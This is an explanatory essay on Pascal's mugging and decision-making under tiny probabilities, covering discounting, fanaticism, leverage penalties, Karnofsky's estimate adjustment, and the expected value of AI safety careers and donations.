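Grouping outcomes doesn't help when the risk is divided among people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Say there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. If every operator fires, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. But if every operator uses Buffon's threshold, each will treat their own chance as zero and decide that firing isn't worth even a small sacrifice, so the asteroid will hit.

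The operators could instead consider their chance as a group. Then what each should do depends on how many other operators there are, even if they are all far apart and can't influence one another. An operator with the only defence system on Earth should not fire, but one among 100,000 should, although each has the same chance of stopping the asteroid.

Kosonen thinks the most difficult problem may be that people who discount small probabilities will pay for things they could have for free. She illustrates this with a similar view, on which you ignore whatever you know to be false. Lottery ticket A pays a fortune if you match all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize if you match at least five. You know that A will lose, so it is worthless to you, but you don't know whether B will. You hold B, and if you match five numbers, somebody will offer to swap it for A. You would then no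 longer know that A will lose, so you would accept. But because you now know that A will lose, you think the swap would be a mistake. You therefore pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by refusing the swap.

Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of discounting leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

For existential risk, it matters which version of discounting you use. Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century is 1 in 100, and a donation would lower it by one in a billion. With tail discounting at Buffon's threshold, you ignore the worst 1 in 10,000 of the possibilities. The remaining 99 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe still counts, and the donation reduces it by the full one in a billion. If you instead ignore unlikely states of the world, you ignore the one in which your donation prevents the catastrophe. Kosonen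 argues that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that our most important decisions matter mainly for their effects on the far future, though it may change what longtermists should work on.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a person on their deathbed. God gives the person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999.

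| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1 in 2 |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 27,618 | 10²⁷⁶¹⁸ | just under 1 in a trillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

In their story the devil talks fast, and the person makes 50,000 trades in an hour and dies that night.

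Every trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1 per cent. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first. (Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.) The devil could start with any certain good and continue down to any probability above zero. Someone who always accepts is therefore a fanatic, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's term.

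One way to avoid this is to hold that, at some point, no finite prize could make up for a slightly lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Turning down one tenfold increase isn't enough, because the devil can offer a hundredfold increase instead, or a googol-fold one. The only other way is to give up transitivity, accepting that each ticket is better than the one before while denying that the last is better than the first. Someone who did so could pay for each trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and start over.

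Both replies to the mugger are timid, but they lead you to stop trading at very different points. If your utility levels off as in the formula above, with years in place of days, you will accept nine trades and refuse the tenth, whatever the prize. That leaves you with about a 99 per cent chance of a billion happy years. If you instead use Buffon's threshold and value has no ceiling, you will accept 9,205 trades, exchanging a certain year for a gamble that fails more than 99.98 per cent of the time.

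Beckstead and Thomas give a further argument against stopping at all. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved version saves 10,000 if you win, except that in 1 per cent of winning cases it malfunctions and saves 999. A second improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 but lowers the 999 to 998. If you win, each improvement has a 99 per cent chance of multiplying the number of people saved by ten, and otherwise saves one fewer person. After 1,000 improvements, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise save nobody. A timid person who thinks the original raffle is at least as good as this one must reject at least one of the improvements or reject transitivity.

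Fanatics also face a problem, because if they will gamble any certain good on a tiny chance of a vast finite reward, they must also gamble it on a tiny chance of an infinite one. This brings back Pascal's wager without anyone having to multiply by infinity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could build a magnificent utopia but instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. They grow less and less hopeful, but they never become certain that the research will fail, so they continue.

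The St Petersburg game is also awkward for fanatics, who think it better than any finite prize and therefore better than every result it could have. In Kosonen's example, you are a fanatic who owns a slightly improved version of the game. Whatever you win, once you learn the amount you will pay $100 to exchange it for a new ordinary game. Foreseeing this, you pay $50 now to make the exchange impossible. So fanatics, like discounters, can end up paying for what they could have kept for free.

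### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson defends the fanatic's verdict on his own example, that a donor should fund research on positronium rather than malaria bednets. He distrusts the intuition against this verdict because people handle small probabilities badly. He reports that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

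He also wants arguments that don't assume the expected-value rule, since that would assume what he is trying to prove. The devil's chain of trades is one, but he admits that some readers will find it easier to refuse a trade than to become fanatics. His later arguments concern what else those who refuse would have to accept. For example, multiplying all the stakes by the same factor could reverse their ranking of two gambles, unless their rankings are absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

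Another argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Hardly anyone denies that the dominant option is better. Kosonen presents a simple version of the argument, close to one of Wilkinson's. You can create one happy life for certain, or take a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of creating 99. Whatever you do, a distant planet will have between 0 and 98 happy lives, with a 2 per cent chance of zero and a 1 per cent chance of each number from 1 to 98. Your gamble pays off exactly when the distant planet has none.

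| Happy lives in both places | Chance if you play safe | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The gamble differs from the safe option only in moving one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. It therefore stochastically dominates the safe option and is better overall. If you also think that what happens on a planet you can't affect shouldn't change which option is better, the gamble must be better even without the planet. The same argument works for a one-in-a-trillion chance, or any other chance above zero, with a larger population on the planet and a larger prize.

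You could resist gambling on a tiny probability of a vast payoff by letting your charitable giving depend on distant events. Wilkinson thinks this is absurd, because your choice between two charities might then depend on how life went in ancient Egypt. He also argues that if you refuse the gamble, you can often know that you would prefer it after learning more about the past, whatever you learned, and still not prefer it now.

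Kosonen shows that the argument isn't conclusive. The principle about distant planets contradicts stochastic dominance when you apply it to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game. A defender could restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but would have to explain why distant events matter in one kind of gamble and not the other. She concludes that there are strong arguments on both sides.

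Under fanaticism, a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would no longer be a reason to reject Bostrom's calculation. But fanaticism guarantees only that, for any given probability, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble. You would still need expected value or a similar rule to show that 10⁵² lives is large enough for this one. A fanatic might also put trying to create infinite value ahead of reducing existential risk. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the two aims may coincide, since a flourishing civilisation would be well placed to find infinite value if that is possible. Preventing climate change would then matter mainly because it improved the odds of finding infinite value, which is a strange reason to care about it.

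### Tarsney's middle way

Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as the only rule. You must never choose an option that another stochastically dominates, but otherwise you may choose as you like. On its own, this seems far too permissive. You could turn down any gamble, however favourable, for a certain good, because the certain good always has a better chance of yielding at least something.

Tarsney points out that if you care about the total value in the world, you are also uncertain how much of it there will be apart from your choice. Once you add this background uncertainty to each option, a good gamble can come to dominate a certain gain.

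To see how, let the certain good be worth v, and let the gamble pay V with probability p. The background doesn't depend on your choice or on the gamble's result. Now pick any total you might hope the world reaches, and call it the target. The certain good makes the difference if the background falls short of the target by no more than v. The gamble makes the difference if the background falls short by no more than V and the gamble also pays. The gamble is therefore at least as good for that target when

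p × (chance of falling short by up to V) ≥ (chance of falling short by up to v)

It dominates if this holds for every target, and strictly for some.

Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000. Suppose also that you are so uncertain about the total number of lives saved apart from your choice that totals within a few thousand of each other are about equally likely. That total is then about 1,000 times as likely to fall short of a given threshold by up to 1,000 lives as by up to one. Since the gamble succeeds only 1 time in 100, it is about ten times as likely as the sure option to make up the shortfall. If the probabilities also decline slowly enough at the extremes, the gamble dominates and rationality requires you to take it.

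The mugger can't exploit this rule just by promising more. However large V becomes, the chance of falling short by up to V can't exceed one, so the left side can't exceed p. If p is one in 10 quadrillion, you may keep your wallet as long as the chance that the background lands within some range one happy day wide is greater than that.

This protection weakens as your uncertainty grows. If you have no idea how many happy days there have been or will be across the universe, every such range might have a probability below one in 10 quadrillion. Kosonen notes that stochastic dominance sometimes requires fanatical choices. Tarsney's proposal also makes your obligations depend on uncertainty about things you can't affect, which Wilkinson found absurd in his opponents' position. Tarsney admits this seems implausible at first but argues that it is reasonable.

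Under the proposal, some long shots at reducing existential risk are required and others are optional. Suppose you could either save a billion people for certain or reduce existential risk by Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰. You could be required to choose the second only if your uncertainty about the rest of the world were spread over at least 10²⁹ lives. Otherwise you may choose either.

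## Should an estimate of a tiny probability be believed?

Someone who maximises expected value, without capping value or ignoring small probabilities, can still refuse the mugger by disputing the probability. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, and doesn't revise it when the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If he had then cut his estimate more than a hundredfold, he would have kept his wallet.

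### Whoever names the second number wins

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game. You name a number n and then I name a number m. I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1, so I only have to name a larger number than yours. Few people would agree to go first, but Bostrom's Pascal does so by stating his odds before the mugger chooses the reward.

Pascal had a better response earlier in the evening, when he gave the promise of 20,000 livres a much lower probability than the promise of 100. Baumann notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. Pascal could use the same reasoning for happy days and lower his credence as the promised number grows.

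Magic may not work like money, though. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with the objection that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any reward, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the magic exists and not on the size of the promise. A commenter replied with an example in which the mugger promises an easy card trick. Even if you had given him one chance in 10³⁰ of keeping any promise he might make, you would now put his chances at about 0.8. If hearing a promise can raise your credence that much, hearing an astronomical number can lower it.

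Your credence that a mugger will keep any given promise can't be lower than your credence that he has unlimited powers and always keeps his word. Hearing a vast promise can lower that second credence, if liars are more likely than honest magicians to promise so much. But if it falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can still win by raising his offer.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, show how hard it is to fix a suitable rule in advance. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal sets his credence that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at

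1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

Pascal also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising exactly x days is 1/2ˣ, which makes the whole offer worth a few billionths of a day. But the mugger says that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. If that is true, the 2ˣ colleagues cancel the 1/2ˣ chance, so each large promise adds about a millionth of a day, and the infinitely many possible promises add up to infinity. Pascal gives this story a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but infinity divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinity.

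Pascal can make the total finite again by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula. The mugger asks what justifies the new formula other than Pascal's wish to keep his wallet, and Pascal has no answer.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested why credence should fall as the mugger's promise grows. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, only a handful of people in every N can be in that person's position. Before considering any evidence, you should put your chance of being one of them at roughly 1 in N. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty. Multiplying a stake of N lives by a credence of about 1/N gives roughly the same result for any N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

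With the leverage penalty alone, the expected benefit is still about one life, which would be well worth five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore also keeps the complexity penalty from Solomonoff induction. That penalty alone is enough to justify refusing smaller offers. A hypothesis that takes more than 332 binary digits to describe starts with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is low enough to offset a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. But the leverage penalty is still needed for a promise to save a googolplex of lives, because that promise is hardly any more complicated to describe.

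Yudkowsky objects that no evidence could then convince you. Even if the mugger opened a fiery portal in the sky and people in the next street started screaming, you would still refuse. Seeing a hundred coin tosses can convince you that they produced a particular sequence, though its prior probability was 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would require about a googol bits of evidence, far more than anyone could take in. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

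The penalty could also make you reject good science. In Yudkowsky's example, a colleague finds simple equations that exactly fit the telescope data on dark energy. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. Anyone who could help destroy humanity now would have power over all those lives, so under the penalty you would have to reject the equations, however well they fit.

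One way to soften the penalty is to multiply your credence by the strength of the evidence and act on the result. Suppose the portal is a billion times as likely to appear if the mugger is honest as if he is lying. Your credence rises from 1/N to a billion/N, so giving him five dollars now saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is. You pay, even though you are still almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious". If the sky opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake. But he couldn't find a better proposal than combining the two penalties, and he called the problem wide open.

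For a future the size of the visible universe, ordinary evidence easily overcomes the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. Your eyes send your brain about a million bits a second, so if you take what you see at face value, a look around the room is enough to show that you are one of those humans.

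Yudkowsky argues that most of the improbability lies in being an Earthling at all, and that being one of perhaps 10,000 people who contribute to a project that saves the galaxies adds comparatively little. Donors can easily confirm that they have donated, but they also need to know whether the project will work. That is much harder to confirm, and it is what critics usually doubt.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an EA Forum post, suggests that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is to assign lower credences to claims with larger stakes. But it concedes that doing so can still lead you to take some long shots.

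### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky disputes the estimate itself and criticises donors who rank charities by rough calculations without considering how rough those calculations are.

He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. It seems clear that the second should rank higher. The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. The first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70 by that formula.

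For charities, Karnofsky starts with a prior, which is what you would expect of an action before seeing the estimate. Let v be the action's true value. Choose units in which your experience gives v a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Somebody now estimates the value at X, but so roughly that it could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this as a normally distributed error with standard deviation X. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of each v is proportional to

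exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/(2X²))

where the first factor comes from experience and the second from the estimate. The product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where v²/2 + (X − v)²/(2X²) is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v − (X − v)/X² = 0

v = X/(1 + X²)

Dario Amodei worked out the general rule at GiveWell's request. You average the prior's mean and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

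| Estimated value X | Corrected value if the error stays at 1 | Corrected value if the error is as large as X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.01 |

The corrected value in the last column falls as the claim grows. Karnofsky concludes that a threat to harm 100 people should carry less weight than a threat to harm one. A flat discount doesn't have this effect. If you assume the estimate is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless, the action is still worth 0.0001 × X, and the mugger can raise X.

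The middle column shows how much the corrected value depends on the error growing with the claim. Independent evidence can reduce the error. If 100 people using unrelated methods each arrived at X = 10, with an error of 10, their average would have an error of 1, and the corrected value would rise from about 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

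The result also depends on the shape of the prior. With a normal distribution, the density at 100 standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²¹⁷¹ of its peak, so no rough estimate could make such a value credible. A fat-tailed prior gives extreme values much more probability. One example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which the chance of exceeding X falls roughly as 1/X. With this prior and the same rough estimates, the corrected value levels off at about 0.95 instead of shrinking towards zero. If the chance of exceeding X fell only as 1/√X, the corrected value would grow roughly as √X, and the mugger could win by raising his offer.

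Toby Ord objected in the comments that the right distribution for a mugging isn't normal or log-normal (normal on a logarithmic scale). Karnofsky replied that these were more reasonable approximations than Ord thought, and that most of his argument didn't depend on them. His advice to distrust rough estimates holds without them, but his claim that larger threats should count for less relies on them. A few actions in history have affected millions of lives, so a thin-tailed prior for what an action can achieve needs some defence.

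Ord also pointed out that the correction is compatible with maximising expected value, since it only changes how you calculate it.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 charities each save exactly 10 lives, and you have an unbiased estimate for each, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be around 22 or 23, so if you choose that charity, you will be disappointed when it saves only 10 lives. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. According to Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, wrote an article for donors about how to beat it, and Karnofsky's post also addressed the problem without naming it.

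Long shots can be overestimated more than other projects because their estimates can be wrong by powers of ten. If 1,000 projects each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of success and the estimates are typically out by a factor of ten, the highest estimate will be more than 1,000 times too high, even if every estimate is honest. Still, a project that seemed a million times better than the alternatives would remain hundreds of times better after a correction of that size.

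*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the lost wallet, and Arnauld advises him to plan for his own mistakes. Suppose that half the muggers Pascal might meet have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, judging by their appearance, and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he has to guess, but the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses.

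Each mugger then offers Pascal an apparent 50 per cent profit on a wallet worth one happy day. If Pascal guesses a chance of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the average chance, these are worth only 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers he trusts least, which he finds bizarre.

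Arnauld's next model is more realistic. Pascal's prior for the mugger's honesty is centred on 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the error in Pascal's estimates has a standard deviation of three. Arnauld says Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225.

That figure seems to be a mistake. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their inverse variances puts the median of Pascal's distribution at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. But expected value depends on the mean, and when probabilities vary by powers of ten, a few high ones pull the mean far above the median. Here it is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², so Pascal should raise his estimate slightly. Even on Russell's figures, the discount is always finite, so a large enough offer still outweighs it.

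### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's dialogue ends with a reply modelled on the many gods objection to Pascal's wager. A stranger points out that Pascal has considered only the unlikely rewards he might get for paying. One of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. Pascal decides that he is just as likely to receive such a reward either way, so the vast rewards cancel out and he keeps his wallet for its ordinary value.

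The balance would have to be exact, as in the earlier attempt to cancel the mugger's threat, and Yudkowsky points out that merely hearing the mugger's promise would tip the balance.

Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's request is evidence against his powers, since someone who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would have little need for Pascal's wallet. This evidence doesn't make a reward for paying and a reward for refusing exactly equally likely. If it makes the reward for refusing likelier, Pascal maximises expected value by refusing, which is the right choice, but for the strange reason that an unknown benefactor might reward him vastly for it. Their stronger argument is that Pascal has no reason to favour either possibility. The dispute is then about whether that entitles him to treat the two as exactly equal.

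They don't extend the reply to every small probability. A car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. Pascal also has reason to step away from the mugger, who might knock him out. The chance of a blow in any given quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but stepping back lowers it in each one. In both cases Pascal knows enough about causes to tell which way his action shifts the odds.

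The risks are symmetrical in only some of Balfour's examples. Nobody knows whether one grocery shop's blue branding or another's orange branding is more likely to avert a war, so those possibilities may cancel, but funding a real laboratory that is close to a vaccine is more likely to stop a plague than to start one. Hiller and Hasan say their reply answers Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical, which they think is true of some of his examples.

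### What a claim about a tiny risk has to show

Kent (2026) says in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that, before a large expected value sways us, we need a lower bound on the probability p, an upper bound on the impact I, and a survey of other hypotheses for which p × I is as high or higher.

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised risk assessments for particle colliders in 2000. Some people feared that collisions might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. Even an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of this allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people alive at the time, or very roughly 10¹³ if future people count.

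A low enough upper bound on the probability of disaster can show that an experiment is safe enough. To show that a danger deserves money, Kent also asks for a lower bound, because the true probability might be far below the upper one. He asks for an upper bound on impact so that nobody can rescue a weak case by raising the stakes. The survey of rival hypotheses is needed because the same money may be better spent on one of them. But the hypothesis with the highest p × I on a long list is likely to be overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse, so its estimate needs correcting.

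Kent's proposal doesn't yet meet his standard. He wants more research into physics beyond quantum theory, partly because it might make computers, and therefore AI, much more powerful. He would prefer humans to make such a discovery while they can still steer AI. He gives a 1 per cent chance that new kinds of measurement would make computing much more powerful in the medium term, and says even credences a thousand times lower could justify the research. These are his considered credences, without lower bounds, and he describes the impacts in words such as "technological and AI revolution". He admits he lacks definitive answers and calls the paper a manifesto for a research programme.

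### Which arguments for existential risk work are affected

Karnofsky heard MIRI's supporters argue that any chance of success is enough. This argument fails the first step of Kent's test because it gives no lower bound on that chance. Without evidence about how the work would reduce the risk, a donor also can't rule out that the work would increase the risk by as much.

Bostrom's calculation is harder to dismiss, because the leverage penalty doesn't rule out stakes of that size. But he stipulates the 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk, and no one could establish an effect that small for a real project. Suppose a project might raise or lower existential risk by one in a million. To know that it lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰ on balance, you would have to know that it is more likely to help than to harm by a margin of one in 100 trillion, and nobody can estimate the odds that finely. If somebody could, these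 replies would give no reason to reject the calculation.

The case for asteroid defence is much stronger. Past impacts provide evidence about the probability of another, and finding an asteroid early is clearly more likely to help than to harm. A small chance of success doesn't weaken the case when good evidence supports the estimate.

For AI, much depends on how well the evidence supports the stated risk and whether a particular project can be expected to lower it. Karnofsky's adjustment discounts rough estimates, whether the probability is large or small. A donor who accepts that the risk from AI is high may still only be guessing what a donation would do.

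## Which probability matters: that of the catastrophe or that of preventing it?

People who work on AI risk often answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the risk isn't small. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in the field, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Nobody argued from one chance in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros). The post's own guess is about 1 per cent, which is roughly how common red hair is, and people regularly plan around chances of that size.

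These are all estimates of the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if you do nothing. A donor also needs to know the chance that their donation would prevent it. One of the post's readers, who works in AI safety, pointed out that a typical person's influence on the risk could be vanishingly small even if the risk itself isn't.

### God's coin

In an April 2026 forum post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley makes the same point with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin that sends everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that he can do it, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he replies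 that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent.

His reply gives you no reason to pay, because the 50 per cent tells you nothing about whether he can control the coin. Let a bajillion be a quadrillion, or 10¹⁵. Your wallet makes the difference only if the stranger is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. The chance of that is

10⁻¹⁵ × ½ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁶

which, with ten quadrillion people, saves five of them in expectation. If hell were certain, the figure would be ten. Doubling the baseline risk has only doubled the value of a very long shot.

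More generally, let r be the baseline risk and q the chance that your action would stop a catastrophe that was otherwise going to happen. Your chance of preventing a catastrophe is r × q, so it can't exceed r. If the baseline risk is one in a billion, your chance is at most one in a billion. If the baseline risk is 50 per cent, your chance could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent, so a high baseline risk doesn't guarantee that your chance is large.

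One reader said that in a world as strange as Thornley's he might hand over the wallet, but the story works without God. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a man in an alley offered to deflect it for your wallet, you would have no better reason to pay him.

Thornley doesn't think that working on AI safety is a mugging. He argues that you are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so your chance of averting a catastrophe is far better than one in a bajillion. That is probably true, but the chance could still be tiny. Suppose each person in the chain, starting with you, has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next. Over four steps, the chance of persuading a president is 1 in 100 million, and the president still has to do something that works.

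### Who is supposed to act?

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion defended the people who answer that the risk is high. The commenter said they are usually talking to someone who has heard a lot about the stakes but little about the probability, and who already accepts that strong measures would reduce the risk. A high baseline risk is enough to answer that person. The commenter added that these conversations are usually about what society or the US government should do, and rarely about whether the listener should change jobs.

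The other participant in the exchange had mostly seen the answer given to individuals who worried that a Pascal's mugging was driving their choice of career. The two largely agreed once they had separated the case of governments from that of individuals. The answer also assumes that if the risk is high, whoever is supposed to act can probably do something about it. This is plausible enough to leave unstated when a government is acting, but much more doubtful when one person is choosing a career.

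The premise could be false even for a government, as the commenter acknowledged, because a disaster can be likely and still impossible to prevent. A government can't control the Sun, but it can restrict the AI systems that companies in its territory build. It is less clear that rival governments would all impose such restrictions, or that the restrictions would work.

### One percentage point among 10,000 people

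An individual's chance of making the difference can be estimated by starting with a group. Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9. If each contributes equally, one person's share is

0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Some 8 billion people are alive today, so that share is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone in the far future.

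The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk a microdoom. In expectation, that reduction would save about 8,000 of the people alive today. The post estimates that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 people through them would take $40 million. Someone who gave them $20,000 a year for 40 years would save 160. A career in AI safety would save as many people alive today, in expectation, if it had one chance in 50 million of preventing extinction.

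The result depends heavily on both inputs.

| People working on the problem | Their combined cut in the risk | One person's share | Expected lives among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
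| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 percentage points | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

In the last row, a whole career is worth about as much as a $40 donation to a malaria charity.

An equal share of the chance of success is an average, and the next person to join will usually add less than that. The post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* compares the value of such a career under different assumptions. A commenter noted that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, and a correction for this was then added to the post's calculation.

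*Microdooms* allows for diminishing returns in its main model, which is the source of a figure that people on the EA Forum have repeated, about 50 in a million for one extra career. The model assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. With 350 people already in the field, the next one adds

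0.20 / (350 × ln 100,000) ≈ 0.00005

which is 50 in a million, or 400,000 expected lives. (The post gives 49.)

The post calls its models extremely naive, and this one has a strange implication. On a logarithmic curve, the first 350 people have already achieved about half of what 100,000 could, so they must have cut the risk by some 10 percentage points, with the second person alone cutting it by more than one point. The estimated effect of one more career also falls quickly as the field grows, to a risk reduction of 5 in a million with 3,500 people and less than 2 in a million with 10,000. A second model in the post assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk linearly by 10 points, which gives 10 in a million for each extra career.

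A third model assumes that a tenth of the people do nine-tenths of the good. The average person then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 286 in a million, but the median person lowers it by only 31 in a million. If you have no idea where you would rank, the average is the right figure for an expected value, though most people who joined would do less good than that.

All these models assume how much the field reduces the risk, then divide that reduction among its members. They show that one person's share needn't be tiny if the field as a whole is effective, but they don't provide evidence that it is.

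A donor's figures can be much lower than a researcher's. A summary of Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities and the far future gives a cautious estimate in which the risk of extinction from AI this century is 0.1 per cent and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. A donation of $10,000 would then have one chance in 10 billion of preventing extinction, which would save an expected 0.8 lives among people alive today. The same money given to a malaria charity would save 2.5, so the donation to AI safety does more good only if future people count as well.

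Kosonen's estimate also shows when the baseline risk matters. If the risk were 10 per cent and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, the donation would save 80 lives in expectation, and the donor could ignore the far future. But this assumes that $1 billion removes the same fraction of a larger risk. If AI is more dangerous because the problem is harder to solve, the money might remove a much smaller fraction.

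### Voting, cancer research and engine failure

Few people refuse to campaign in an election just because they are unlikely to change the result. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, a 2012 blog post, Wiblin guesses that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of swinging the outcome. He has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. He then guesses that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance 10 to 100 times smaller, which is between one in a billion and one in a million. At today's population, that equals between 8 and 8,000 expected lives saved.

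The arithmetic of voting explains why such small chances can be worth taking. A common estimate puts the chance that one vote decides an election with n voters at k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race looks. If a win for the better candidate is worth b to each voter, the expected benefit of your vote is

(k/n) × n × b = k × b

and the size of the electorate cancels out. With k = 5 and b = $100, your vote is worth $500 to the electorate as a whole, whether that is ten thousand people or a hundred million. In the larger election you are much less likely to matter, but you affect correspondingly more people if you do.

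The arithmetic for existential risk is similar to that for voting, but the evidence for the numbers differs. Past results and polls show how close elections tend to be, and everyone knows which candidate a vote helps. Nobody has a comparable record of AI safety careers preventing extinction. Wiblin's figure for existential risk is a guess derived from another guess, and he asks readers who disagree to accept it for the sake of argument. People may also vote out of duty or to keep democracy going, so voting doesn't prove that they accept multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

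Commenters on the EA Forum had a similar disagreement about cancer research. One asked whether looking for a breakthrough in treatment was a Pascal's mugging, since any one researcher is unlikely to find it. Another answered that cancer researchers make several real advances every year, and that someone at a leading institution has a decent chance of contributing to one. Clinical trials measure how much good a new drug does, and a drug that adds a few months of life is worth having even if it cures nobody. Making a difference in AI safety is harder, and so is knowing whether you have made one.

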